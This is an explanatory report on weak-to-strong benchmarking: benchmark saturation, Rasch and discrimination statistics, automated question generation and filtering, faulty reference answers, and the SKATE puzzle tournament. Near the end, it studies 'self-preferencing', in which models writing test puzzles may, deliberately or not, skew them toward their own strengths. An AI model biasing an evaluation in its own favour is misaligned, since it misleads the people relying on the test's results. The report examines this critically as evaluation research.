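# Weak-to-strong benchmarking: evaluating language models through the questions they write and the weaker models that answer them

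## What is weak-to-strong benchmarking, and why was it proposed?

Weak-to-strong benchmarking is a group of methods for comparing language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) when no one more capable than the models is available to write the test. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. Usually, a person who knows the subject better than the models writes the questions and answers. Weak-to-strong methods give some of that work to models, including ones much weaker than the best. In one version, weaker models write questions that are used to rank stronger models. In the other, a strong model writes the questions, and its score depends on how weaker models' answers divide.

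"Weak-to-strong benchmarking" is a loose name. Papers in the area call their methods "calibrated question generation", "self-play" or "critique-resilient" benchmarking, and they call the model that writes a question its author or the benchmarker. In this report, the *asker* writes a question, and a *solver* answers a question that someone else wrote.

### Why ordinary benchmarks run out

An ordinary benchmark consists of questions, a reference answer for each question (the answer that counts as correct) and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. For example, the research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of original problems that expert mathematicians write and vet. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns 1 point and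 a wrong or missing one earns 0. The headline figure is the percentage of problems the model got right.

That percentage is useful only while models' scores differ. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are within statistical noise of each other and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models bunch together at a low score, such as 20%, the paper calls it stagnation, which a better generation of models can end. Nearly half of the 60 text benchmarks in the study were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but the evidence is thin because the sample had only 4 private benchmarks. Benchmarks put together by experts were less prone to saturation.

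FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, went from almost unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. Epoch released it on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdocs who put weeks of research into a single question. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A few days later, Wolf (2025) put it at 6.3% in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch AI then reported scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

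In June 2026, after OpenAI found more mistakes in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch audited the benchmark, corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and dropped another 7, which left 43. Because 19 of the original 50 problems were flawed, scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable, and some of the later rise may come from better questions. On the new set, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). It also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and 量子位 reports that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

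The percentages make the gaps between the top models look bigger than they are. Epoch scores models on the 41 of 43 problems it keeps private, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers. 量子位 reports 90.2% for Fable 5 and The Decoder reports 88%, a difference of one problem. Astra's lead over Fable 5 is therefore three or four problems, and by the usual standard-error formula, chance could produce a gap that size on so short a test. A better model than Astra could solve only one more problem. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and FrontierMath isn't among the tests that thezvi lists from the launch graphs in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is consistent with the test no longer being able to separate the best models, though it doesn't prove it.

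Measuring models is getting harder outside mathematics too. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human programmer. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the method needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 did some of the hardest tasks METR had, and the resulting estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR was still reporting similar trouble in November 2026, when the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to the tests behind a well-known ranking of models, lists several once-standard exams (MMLU-Pro,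 MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond) as legacy evaluations.

### Who can write the next test?

The standard remedy is to write harder questions. This has worked several times, but each round needs more capable writers. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this progression in mathematics from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (MATH), a harder competition (AIME) and finally FrontierMath. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, but xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 as soon as the problems were released. A schoolteacher can write a GSM8K question, while a FrontierMath Tier 4 question takes a specialist several weeks. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that problem writers must understand more mathematics than the models do in order to find where the models fall short.

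Checking a benchmark's answers gets harder too. Epoch already used models to help correct FrontierMath's answer key during its audit. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one.

Marro and colleagues go further and write that people can no longer reliably produce challenging questions with verified answers. That seems too strong, because people can still set questions beyond their own ability when a machine can check the answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom assembled 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To score, a model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so nobody needed to know the answers in advance. But people have much less control over how hard such questions turn out to be, and most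 subjects have no equivalent of Lean.

### Weaker askers and stronger askers

Weak-to-strong benchmarking relies on the fact that writing a question, answering it and checking the answer can take different amounts of skill. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors of the product. The asker knows the answer without being good at factoring, and anyone can check a reply by multiplying the factors.

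In one direction, weaker models write the questions and stronger models are scored on their answers, as in SKATE, a tournament in which models set tasks for one another. A weak asker needn't be able to work out the answer to its own question in the ordinary way, but it needs some other source for a reference answer, as with the primes. It also has to write separating questions, which some solvers answer correctly and others don't. This second requirement seems harder to meet, because it isn't obvious why a weak model would know where two strong models differ. But it may not need to know if questions take little effort to write, because it can write a great many and the results will show which ones separate the solvers.

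In the other direction, a strong model writes the questions and is scored on how weaker models answer them. In Ask-E, the benchmark of Pratt and colleagues, the asker is given two solvers and has to write a question that exactly one of them gets right. It is easy to write a question that both get right, or one that both get wrong, such as their example of asking the solver to guess a number between one and a million. They argue that to write a question only one solver gets right, the asker has to understand what the solution demands, which is at least as hard as solving the problem. If they are right, weaker models can be used to grade a stronger one. The weak point in the argument is that an asker might succeed without this understanding, for instance by finding a quirk of one solver that has little to do with mathematics.

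There is also a mixed form, used in *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which each model writes problems for all the others and solves theirs. *MathDuels* cites as a precedent a 1535 contest between Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia. Each man set the other thirty problems and lodged them with a notary, and whoever had solved more after fifty days would win. Tartaglia won by solving all thirty of Fior's problems, while Fior solved none.

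Weak-to-strong generalization has a similar name but is about training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) finetuned strong models on labels from a weaker model, and the strong models consistently outperformed their weak supervisor. A weak-to-strong benchmark uses the weaker model's questions or answers for measurement and does not change the strong model.

### The Rasch model

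Every version of the idea needs questions of the right difficulty, and a formula from the statistics of exams, the Rasch model, makes "right" precise. It gives each solver an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer then depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

A solver whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance rises to 73%, and at three units it is 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to set the scale by fixing one value or an average.

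The researchers start with a table of which solver answered which question correctly, and a computer finds the solver abilities and question difficulties that fit the table best. Nobody has to judge in advance how hard a question is, which is useful when the questions may be too hard for the researchers. Xu and colleagues fit this model to their results. Marro and colleagues use the same curve but split each question's difficulty into a part due to the asker and a part due to the question. They also caution that the estimated difficulty can depend on the prompts that produced the questions.

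Suppose two solvers have abilities 1 and −1. On a question of difficulty 0 the stronger one succeeds 73% of the time and the weaker one 27%. If luck strikes each of them independently, the chance that only the stronger succeeds is 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%, and the chance that only the weaker succeeds is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%. Exactly one of them succeeds, then, in about 61% of cases (the rounding hides a little). Other difficulties give this:

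| Difficulty | Stronger solver succeeds | Weaker solver succeeds | Exactly one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99% | 95% | 5% |
| −2 | 95% | 73% | 29% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 27% | 5% | 29% |
| 4 | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Both solvers nearly always succeed at difficulty −4 and nearly always fail at difficulty 4. Questions at these two levels are equally poor at separating the solvers. A test made of such questions would have to be about eleven times as long as a test at difficulty 0 to produce as many splits.

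When exactly one of these two models succeeds, the odds that it's the stronger one are about 7.4 to 1 in every row. These odds are e², where 2 is the gap in ability, and they don't depend on the question's difficulty. Under this statistical model, a question that is much too easy or too hard isn't misleading, but it rarely separates the two.

A single split is still weak evidence. On a question exactly at their level, two solvers with identical abilities would split 50% of the time by luck alone, which isn't so far below 61%. Over many questions, the better solver is the one that is right in most of the splits. The formula also simplifies by giving each solver one number. A solver that is strong in algebra but poor at counting problems has no single ability, so its rank will depend on the mix of questions.

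In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 problems on Tier 4 but only 2 of the 68 open Erdős problems. Tier 4 can hardly show whether a new model is better than Astra, because only one problem is left, and the Erdős set has only two problems on which another model could do worse.

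## How are questions chosen so that they separate models?

To find questions that separate models, researchers usually collect or generate more questions than they need, test them on a pool of existing models, and keep, drop or rewrite each question depending on which models get it right. If they keep questions because models fail them, they will also keep questions with wrong reference answers, because models nearly always "fail" those.

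### The discrimination index

Exam designers have a simple measure of how well a question separates test-takers. Rank the models by their score on the whole test, split them into a top group and a bottom group, and compute this for each question:

$$D = \text{share correct in the top group} - \text{share correct in the bottom group}$$

Suppose there are ten models, split into a top five and a bottom five. On a sound question, four of the top five and one of the bottom five answer correctly, so D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On another question, one of the top five and three of the bottom five answer correctly, so D = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If every model succeeds or every model fails, D is 0.

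A negative value means that models which do worse on the whole test do better on this question. The first thing to suspect is an error in the reference answer. If the asker made a common mistake, stronger models that answer correctly will be marked wrong, while weaker models that make the same mistake will be marked correct. An ambiguous question can also produce a negative value.

Luck can also make D negative when the pool is small. If all ten models had a 50% chance on some question, D would be −0.4 or lower about 17% of the time. For a question that strong models solve 80% of the time and weak models 20%, this would happen less than once in a thousand. Both figures assume that models fail independently, and related models often don't. So a negative value is a good reason to have a person check the question, but it doesn't prove the question is broken.

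*IDGen* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to writing test questions automatically. The team, mostly at Tencent, started with about 6,000 questions from human annotators. Tencent's model Hunyuan rewrote them using a list of strategies, such as adding a variable to a maths problem or restricting the words allowed in an answer. Two models then checked each maths problem step by step, and both had to rate it reasonable. Three models voted on the reference answers to the maths problems, and mathematicians corrected the results where necessary.

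To measure how well a question discriminates between models, Lin and colleagues used experts' grades, from 0 to 4, of several models' answers to it. They sorted the models by grade, subtracted the bottom half's average from the top half's, and divided by 4. As they describe it, the sorting uses only the grades on that question, so the index can never be negative. If two of four models get a 3 ("right") and the other two get a 1 ("wrong"), the index is 0.5, above the 0.25 that counts as high, even if the two that were wrong are the best models in the pool. This version of the index therefore measures how far apart the models are on a question, but it can't identify a question on which weaker models outscore stronger ones.

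When 104 experts graded five models, the questions Hunyuan had rewritten from hard originals had an average index of 0.204, compared with 0.140 for WizardLM, the best public dataset in the comparison. Much of that lead seems to come from the choice of originals. When Lin and colleagues applied the same method to 175 ordinary questions from another dataset, the index rose from 0.061 to 0.137, which is no better than WizardLM's. They also trained a model to predict a question's discrimination level before anyone answers it, and its predictions agreed with human evaluations 72% of the time. That could save a lot of grading, though a predictor trained on the models of 2024 may fail to identify which questions separate later ones.

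### Searching for topics and rewriting questions

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searches for whole topics that models find hard. In each of eight rounds, the asker, GPT-4 Turbo, proposes five topics within a subject, such as "Fordism" within economics, and writes about 50 questions on each. Unlike the solvers, it can use a Wikipedia article for factual questions, Python libraries for mathematics or a translation system for other languages. A solver answers the questions, and the asker uses the solver's accuracy on each topic to propose harder topics. The solvers in this loop were GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models, all weaker than the best of the 17 models that Li and colleagues later ranked.

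At the end, all 17 models answer the questions, and the topic with the highest total wins:

$$\text{novelty} + \text{difficulty} + 10 \times \text{separability}$$

Difficulty is 1 minus the best model's accuracy. Separability is the average distance between a model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all the models. Novelty is higher when the models' ranking on the topic is hard to predict from their results on older tests.

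The extra help was essential. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without Wikipedia, the best models answered all of them correctly and the median model got 95%. When it wrote them with Wikipedia, the best model got only 68%.

The effect on separability was much smaller. It was about 1 percentage point higher than on human-written tests in history, economics and science, and less than half a point higher in the multilingual test. In mathematics it fell from 17.8 to 12.2 points. The total score also includes novelty and difficulty, which contributed 0.43 and 0.32 for the winning economics topic, compared with 0.26 for separability.

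Novelty can even conflict with the discrimination index. Google's Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the human-written economics tests but ranked 16th on Fordism. This may reflect a real gap in its knowledge, which is what Li and colleagues were looking for, but faulty questions could also make good models do unexpectedly badly on a topic. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the questions overall and about 7% in history and science. These error rates are too low to explain a fall of ten places unless the errors were concentrated in the Fordism questions.

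Liu, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *ArenaBencher*, keep the existing benchmark and rewrite it one question at a time. They were mainly worried that models had seen the old questions in training. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o describes the skill that the original question tests.
2. It writes five new versions that should test the same skill, each with an answer.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as judge, discards versions with a wrong answer or a different skill.
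4. Three models, drawn at random from a pool of six, try the remaining versions. The versions on which they do worst on average go back to GPT-4o as examples for the next round.
5. After three rounds, the version on which the models did worst replaces the original.

The new questions were much harder. The best model's accuracy fell from 90% on GSM8K's grade-school problems to 59% on the new ones. Three mathematically trained annotators checked 100 of the new problems and judged 96 correct. One of the other four, about speed and distance, was unsolvable because it left out the time limit.

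But harder questions didn't separate the models better. Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the method improves separability, but in their results it fell on all three tasks in the default setting, from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K, from 17.1 to 14.5 on a set of harmful requests and from 8.5 to 7.2 on commonsense questions. They attribute the drop to scores bunching together as the questions get harder. When one model gave feedback instead of three, separability rose slightly on two of the tasks. These results make sense, because step 4 looks for questions that all the sampled models do badly on, and a question that every model fails has a discrimination index of 0.

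Liu and colleagues also score the result on two measures that conflict. They want high separability and high "fairness", by which they mean that failures are spread evenly across the models. But a model's failure rate is 100% minus its accuracy, so the two measures always add up to 100 (87.8 and 12.2 for the new GSM8K), and any gain in this kind of fairness is an equal loss of separability.

### Estimating difficulty and competence together

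Counting how many models fail a question is a crude way to measure its difficulty, because it treats a failure by the best model and a failure by the worst one alike. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, weight each failure by the competence of the model that failed, and each success by the difficulty of the question it solved:

$$\text{competence}(m) \propto \sum_{q\ \text{solved by}\ m} \frac{\text{difficulty}(q)}{S(q)} \qquad \text{difficulty}(q) \propto \sum_{m\ \text{failing}\ q} \frac{\text{competence}(m)}{F(m)}$$

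Here S(q) is the number of models that solved question q, and F(m) is the number of questions that model m failed. A question's difficulty score is split equally among the models that solved it, so a lone solver gets the whole score and each of twenty solvers gets a twentieth. A model's competence is likewise split equally among the questions it failed. Each of those questions gets a hundredth of the model's competence if it failed 100, and a ten-thousandth if it failed 10,000. A rare failure by a good model therefore raises a question's difficulty much more than one of many failures by a poor model.

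Each formula uses the other's result, so the computer starts with equal scores for every model and question and alternates between the formulas until the scores stop changing. This took nine rounds in the team's speed tests. The full method also gives every model and question a small fixed share, which guarantees that the scores settle. The circularity is deliberate. Hu, Zhang and colleagues argue on the poster for *EIP* that a question is hard because competent models fail it, and a model is competent because it solves questions that other competent models fail.

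Zhang and colleagues ran this on 30 models and 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. With only large models in the pool, 58% of the questions came out as far too easy, and with only small or only medium models, over 30% came out as impossible. With all sizes together, these extremes fell below 3%. Removing half the models at random hardly changed the order of the questions, but a random half still contains models of every size. This suggests that in weak-to-strong benchmarking, a pool of only weak models will not distinguish well between difficult questions.

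They also asked 20 people which of two questions was harder, for 70 pairs. EIP agreed with the majority on 90% of the pairs, a simple count of failures on 63%, and the Rasch model on 50%, which is chance level. The Rasch result is odd because, when every model answers every question, the Rasch model should put the questions in the same order as a simple count. The difference probably comes from how ties were broken or how the model was fitted, so it is weak evidence against the Rasch model. EIP's agreement with the individual judges shown in the main results was much lower than 90%, ranging from 37% to 74%.

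EIP also can't tell a hard question from one with a wrong reference answer. A question's difficulty goes up when competent models fail it, so a weak model that happens to match a wrong reference answer gets a large reward. Qwen2-0.5B, a tiny model with 20% accuracy, ranks above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which has 30%, because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions while DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Both rates are below the 10% expected from random guessing on multiple-choice questions with ten options. Some of the benchmarks are multiple choice, so guessing may explain part of Qwen2's advantage.

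### Checking that a question can be answered

A question that models fail is more informative if a model can answer it once it has the missing information. *SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a test of sign-language translation. The test measures whether a translation keeps the facts of the original, such as a place or a temperature, so it needed questions that nobody could answer without the sentence.

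For each sentence, the model DeepSeek-Chat-V3.2 writes a question with one correct and four wrong options. The model then tries to answer it without seeing the sentence. If it succeeds, the question is too easy to guess, so it writes new wrong options and tries again. If it still succeeds, the question is dropped. A second model, GPT-5.1, must also fail to answer without the sentence. Finally, DeepSeek must answer correctly when given the sentence.

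Of 2,294 questions about weather forecasts, 1,471 passed the first test and 424 more passed with new options. The last two checks reduced these 1,895 to 1,373. In a second dataset with more varied content, 977 of 1,743 questions remained. Twenty people rated over a fifth of the final questions, and the average rating was 4.8 out of 5 for the forecast questions and 4.7 for the second dataset.

The final check removes many faulty questions that a filter based only on failure would keep. If the question is unclear or the reference answer doesn't follow from the sentence, the model will usually fail even when it can see the sentence. The check isn't independent, because DeepSeek also wrote the questions and may repeat its own mistakes. It also discards some good questions, since a model guessing among five options will be right a fifth of the time.

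The resulting test separated two translation systems that score about equally on the usual measures of word overlap. On the forecasts, one kept 75% of the facts and the other 69%. But the method needs a text that contains the answer. For a hard mathematics problem, the closest equivalent is a full solution, and somebody has to know whether it is right.

### What happens when only failures are kept

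Most attempts to make a hard benchmark have no such check, and the simplest filter keeps whatever a strong model gets wrong. Suppose there are 2,000 candidate questions and 5% of them, or 100, have a wrong reference answer. This is a realistic rate, close to what the human checkers found for AutoBencher and ArenaBencher. Assume that the model never matches a wrong reference answer, so all 100 faulty questions pass the filter. The number of sound questions that pass depends on how good the model is:

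| Share of sound questions the model solves | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 99% | 19 | 100 | 84% |

When a benchmark keeps only the questions a model fails, a better model leaves a larger share of faulty questions. Suppose 100 of 2,000 questions are faulty, and the model fails all of those but solves 95% of the sound ones. The benchmark then keeps 95 sound questions and 100 faulty ones, and human reviewers would have to find 95 of the faulty ones to get the error rate back down to 5%. Requiring several strong models to fail raises the error rate further, because fewer sound questions survive and the faulty ones still do.

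Keeping the questions that separate two models works much better. Suppose a second, weaker model solves 80% of the sound questions, and researchers keep those that exactly one model gets right. If the models fail independently, 23% of the sound questions pass, or 437. A faulty question passes only if exactly one model happens to match the wrong answer. If each model does so 5% of the time, about 10 faulty questions pass, making up only 2% of the kept set.

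This protection is weaker if the weaker model tends to make the same mistake as the asker. If the weaker model gives the asker's wrong answer half the time, about 50 faulty questions pass and make up 10% of the kept set. In nearly all of these, the weaker model gets the point. Only about 124 of the kept questions favour the weaker model, and about 48 of those are faulty, so checking these 124 would catch almost all the faults. The practical use of a negative discrimination index is to identify these questions for checking.

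Audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) suggest how bad the problem gets in practice. The benchmark has 2,500 difficult questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities, and its makers used leading models to screen out questions that were too easy. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts judge each question, compared the reference answer with eight attempts by each of several models, and left the decision to their own experts at Alibaba. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

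The 73% includes revisions that changed only the written explanation, which has no effect on scores, and questions marked "uncertain", often because the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide. The scores give a better estimate of how many questions were wrong. On text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14% to 52%. On the full text-only set it rose by 10 points, from 33% to 43%. If the changed questions account for the whole rise, they make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for the other models gives 24% to 29%. These estimates still include some repairs to notation as well as wrong answers.

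One of the errors concerns speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what fraction of the draft is accepted if the same model fills both roles. The reference answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between operations on computer chips. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a model that reasoned correctly about the technique would have lost the point.

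GPT-5.2 did better on the repaired questions (52%) than on the corrected test as a whole (43%). This fits the idea that many of these questions got through the filter because they were faulty, not because they were hard. But the score could also be higher because models' answers were part of the evidence for the repairs, so the new reference answers may lean towards the answers models tend to give.

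A separate audit of physics questions found fewer errors, but still many. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue depends on a maximum number of load cycles, for which one million and ten million are both standard choices. Neither audit can show how many errors are due to the filter, because hard questions are also harder to write and check.

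The errors affected the scores more than the ranking. All seven models for which Zhai and colleagues report results gained 8 to 12 points on the full set, and none overtook another, although two that had been tied moved slightly apart. At these scores, the faulty questions mostly did little to separate the models. They would matter more near the top of the scale, where a model that solved every sound question would still appear to have room to improve.

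### Does the filter penalise some models more than others?

Using one model as the filter is unfair to that model. Suppose two equally good models each solve 80% of the candidate questions, and researchers keep only the questions that the first one failed. The first model scores 0% on those questions. The second would score 80% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. A model closely related to the first would probably score in between, because it shares some of its weaknesses.

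The best direct evidence comes from *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), which filtered test questions against one model at a time and then compared 18 pretrained models on the remaining questions. Models built on the same pretrained model as the one used as the filter lost disproportionately many points. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter, especially when the filter was a strong model. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed about the answer, further evidence that selecting questions that models fail also selects doubtful ones. The models tested are much older than current ones, but the mechanism does not depend on their age.

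ArenaBencher addresses this by spreading the selection over several models, but it isn't clear that this is enough. The pool had three Llama models, two Qwen models and one Mistral model. On GSM8K, the Mistral model lost 13 points while the others lost 32 to 48, and it moved from fifth place to third. A penalty on related models would produce this pattern, but the others could also have memorised more of the original problems. The pattern doesn't hold on the other two tasks, and on the harmful requests the Mistral model got worse by more than any other.

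Li and colleagues tested for a different bias, that of the asker towards its own family, and found no sign of it. With GPT-4 Turbo as the asker, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came first, and the GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead. This doesn't settle whether the search was unfair to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Mistral models, whose failures guided it. One could test this by rerunning the search without one of these families and checking whether that family's rank improves.

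## Can questions written by weaker models rank stronger ones?

In the SKATE tournament (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, August 2025), models set one another programming puzzles. On puzzles written by four weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.5, as most people would expect. This is direct evidence that questions from weaker models can be used to rank stronger ones, but the case was fairly easy because Sonnet 3.5 was hardly stronger than the best of the four.

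### How SKATE works

Every SKATE puzzle is a short Python program, and the solver has to predict what it prints. One puzzle that models wrote during development turns each letter of "Hello" into its place in the alphabet, multiplies that by the letter's position in the word, and adds up the results to get 177. SKATE runs the program and uses the output as the reference answer, so nobody has to work out the answer or judge it.

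The task predates SKATE. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes CruxEval-O, a widely used benchmark in which models infer what short Python functions return. In SKATE, the models also write the programs.

A weak asker can set a question that it can't answer itself, because running the code provides the answer. One example in the SKATE paper is `print(pow(137, 25, 143))`, which raises 137 to the 25th power and prints the remainder after dividing by 143. Python prints 111 immediately, but a solver without Python has to know a shortcut or work with a 54-digit number. The asker can make the puzzle harder by typing a larger exponent.

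A game lasts 50 rounds, and each asker tries to write one new puzzle per round. Its prompt is to make the puzzle as hard as possible for its opponents while still being able to predict the output itself at least 55% of the time. In the version Gould and colleagues used for the main game, the asker also sees its earlier puzzles and its own success rate on each. It should aim for puzzles it gets right 60% to 80% of the time.

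Askers could win by repeating one good trick, so SKATE has a similarity filter. It converts each puzzle into a list of numbers that represents its content and rejects any puzzle too close to an earlier one. Gould and colleagues chose the cut-off, a distance of 0.336 (identical puzzles have a distance of 0), by inspecting 2,977 puzzles from three models. Each asker gets a limited number of attempts per round, so some finish with fewer than 50 puzzles.

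Solvers choose from four options. When Gould and colleagues tested Sonnet 3.5 on 10 puzzles, its success rate depended heavily on which wrong options it saw and in what order. SKATE therefore keeps nine wrong options for every puzzle. For each attempt it draws three of them at random and shuffles them with the correct answer. It repeats this until the standard error of the solver's success rate is no more than 0.05:

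$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} \le 0.05$$

Here p is the share of correct answers so far and N is the number of attempts. A solver that is right half the time needs 100 attempts, and one that is right 95% of the time needs 19. At the extremes, the rule can stop the sampling too early. For example, if every answer in the first batch is correct, the formula gives an error of zero, although the solver might have failed on a later attempt.

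SKATE then converts the success rates into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for online games. TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill and a margin of uncertainty. Wins raise the estimate and losses lower it, and unexpected results change it more. The uncertainty shrinks as results come in.

TrueSkill needs winners and losers, which SKATE can determine in two ways. Relative scoring compares solvers' success rates on the same puzzle, while absolute scoring compares each solver's rate with a fixed standard. If the standard were 55%, absolute scoring would treat solvers at 60% and 95% alike, while relative scoring would favour the latter. The main six-player game used relative scoring.

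### The central test

To find out whether weak askers can rank strong solvers, Gould and colleagues built up a game in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote puzzles, and the answers gave a first ranking of these four.
2. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same puzzles without writing any of their own.
3. Sonnet 3.5 started writing puzzles too.
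4. Sonnet 4 did the same.

The puzzles from the four weaker models already separated the two Sonnets at step 2, and the ranking changed little when the Sonnets wrote puzzles too. Gould and colleagues also added the two Sonnets in the opposite order and got the same ranking.

Some of this stability was expected, because the four weaker models' answers had not changed at step 2 and so their order was unlikely to change. The stability at steps 3 and 4 is more informative, because puzzles from stronger askers could have revealed differences that puzzles from weaker askers did not.

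The ratings from the full six-player game, in which every model wrote puzzles, give an idea of how far apart the models were:

| Model | Role in the central test | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | stronger solver | 30.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | stronger solver | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | weaker asker | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | weaker asker | 24.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | weaker asker | 21.8 |
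| Claude Haiku 3.5 | weaker asker | 21.7 |

Sonnet 3.5's TrueSkill rating is only one point above Gemini 2.0 Flash's. At TrueSkill's usual settings, a player with a one-point lead should win about 57% of matches, and a five-point lead, like Sonnet 4's over Sonnet 3.5, should raise that to about 80%. On MMLU-Pro, a conventional benchmark, Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.1 percentage points higher than both GPT-4o and Gemini.

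So SKATE's test compared Sonnet 3.5, which was about as strong as the best askers, with Sonnet 4, which was much stronger. Puzzles of the right difficulty for these askers were also about right for Sonnet 3.5, which left plenty of room for Sonnet 4 to do better. To replace expert question writers, weak askers will have to separate two models that are both far stronger than they are, and SKATE didn't test that.

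The result also rests on a single pair of models. Puzzles unrelated to ability would put two models in the expected order half the time, though they would rarely produce such a wide gap. A bias towards Anthropic's models is unlikely to explain the gap, because both Sonnets come from Anthropic and should benefit about equally from the two Haiku models' puzzles.

Individual puzzles didn't always follow the overall ranking. On one, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right every time, while the other four models, including Sonnet 3.5, were right 5% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%, so those four were probably misreading the program systematically. Python produced the reference answer, so the gap is much more likely to be a real difference between the models than an error in the answer key.

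### Do models write questions that favour themselves?

A model that writes part of the test could bias it in its own favour, deliberately or not. Gould and colleagues grouped the puzzles by the model that wrote them and compared each model's success rate with those of its competitors. They then kept only the puzzles that the model that wrote them solved more than 55% of the time, as if it had to check each puzzle before submitting it.

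On these filtered puzzles, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4 each did better, relative to the competition, on their own puzzles than any other model did. Sonnet 3.5 came close. Haiku 3.5 had no result because none of its puzzles passed the filter. Gould and colleagues conclude that models can write questions that suit their own abilities, which they call "self-preferencing".

The filter alone could produce much of this pattern. For example, six equally good models might each always solve a random half of the puzzles and never solve the other half. If researchers keep only the puzzles that the asker solves, the asker scores 100% on them and the other five average 50%, even if no model writes puzzles that favour itself. Researchers could measure the size of this effect by filtering GPT-4o's puzzles on Gemini's success rate. If Gemini then scored highest on them, the filter would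 be responsible.

Self-preference can't have directly affected step 2 of the central test, because neither Sonnet model wrote any of the puzzles. This is a practical advantage of having weaker models write the questions, since the models being compared can't skew them in their own favor.

### Do askers learn what their opponents find hard?

The askers adjusted the difficulty of their puzzles over the 50 rounds. GPT-4o and the two Sonnets started with puzzles that were too easy for them, while Gemini and the two Haiku models started with puzzles they couldn't answer themselves. Most then moved towards a difficulty in between. The Sonnets' puzzles also became steadily harder for their competitors, and Sonnet 4's kept getting harder after its own success rate had levelled off.

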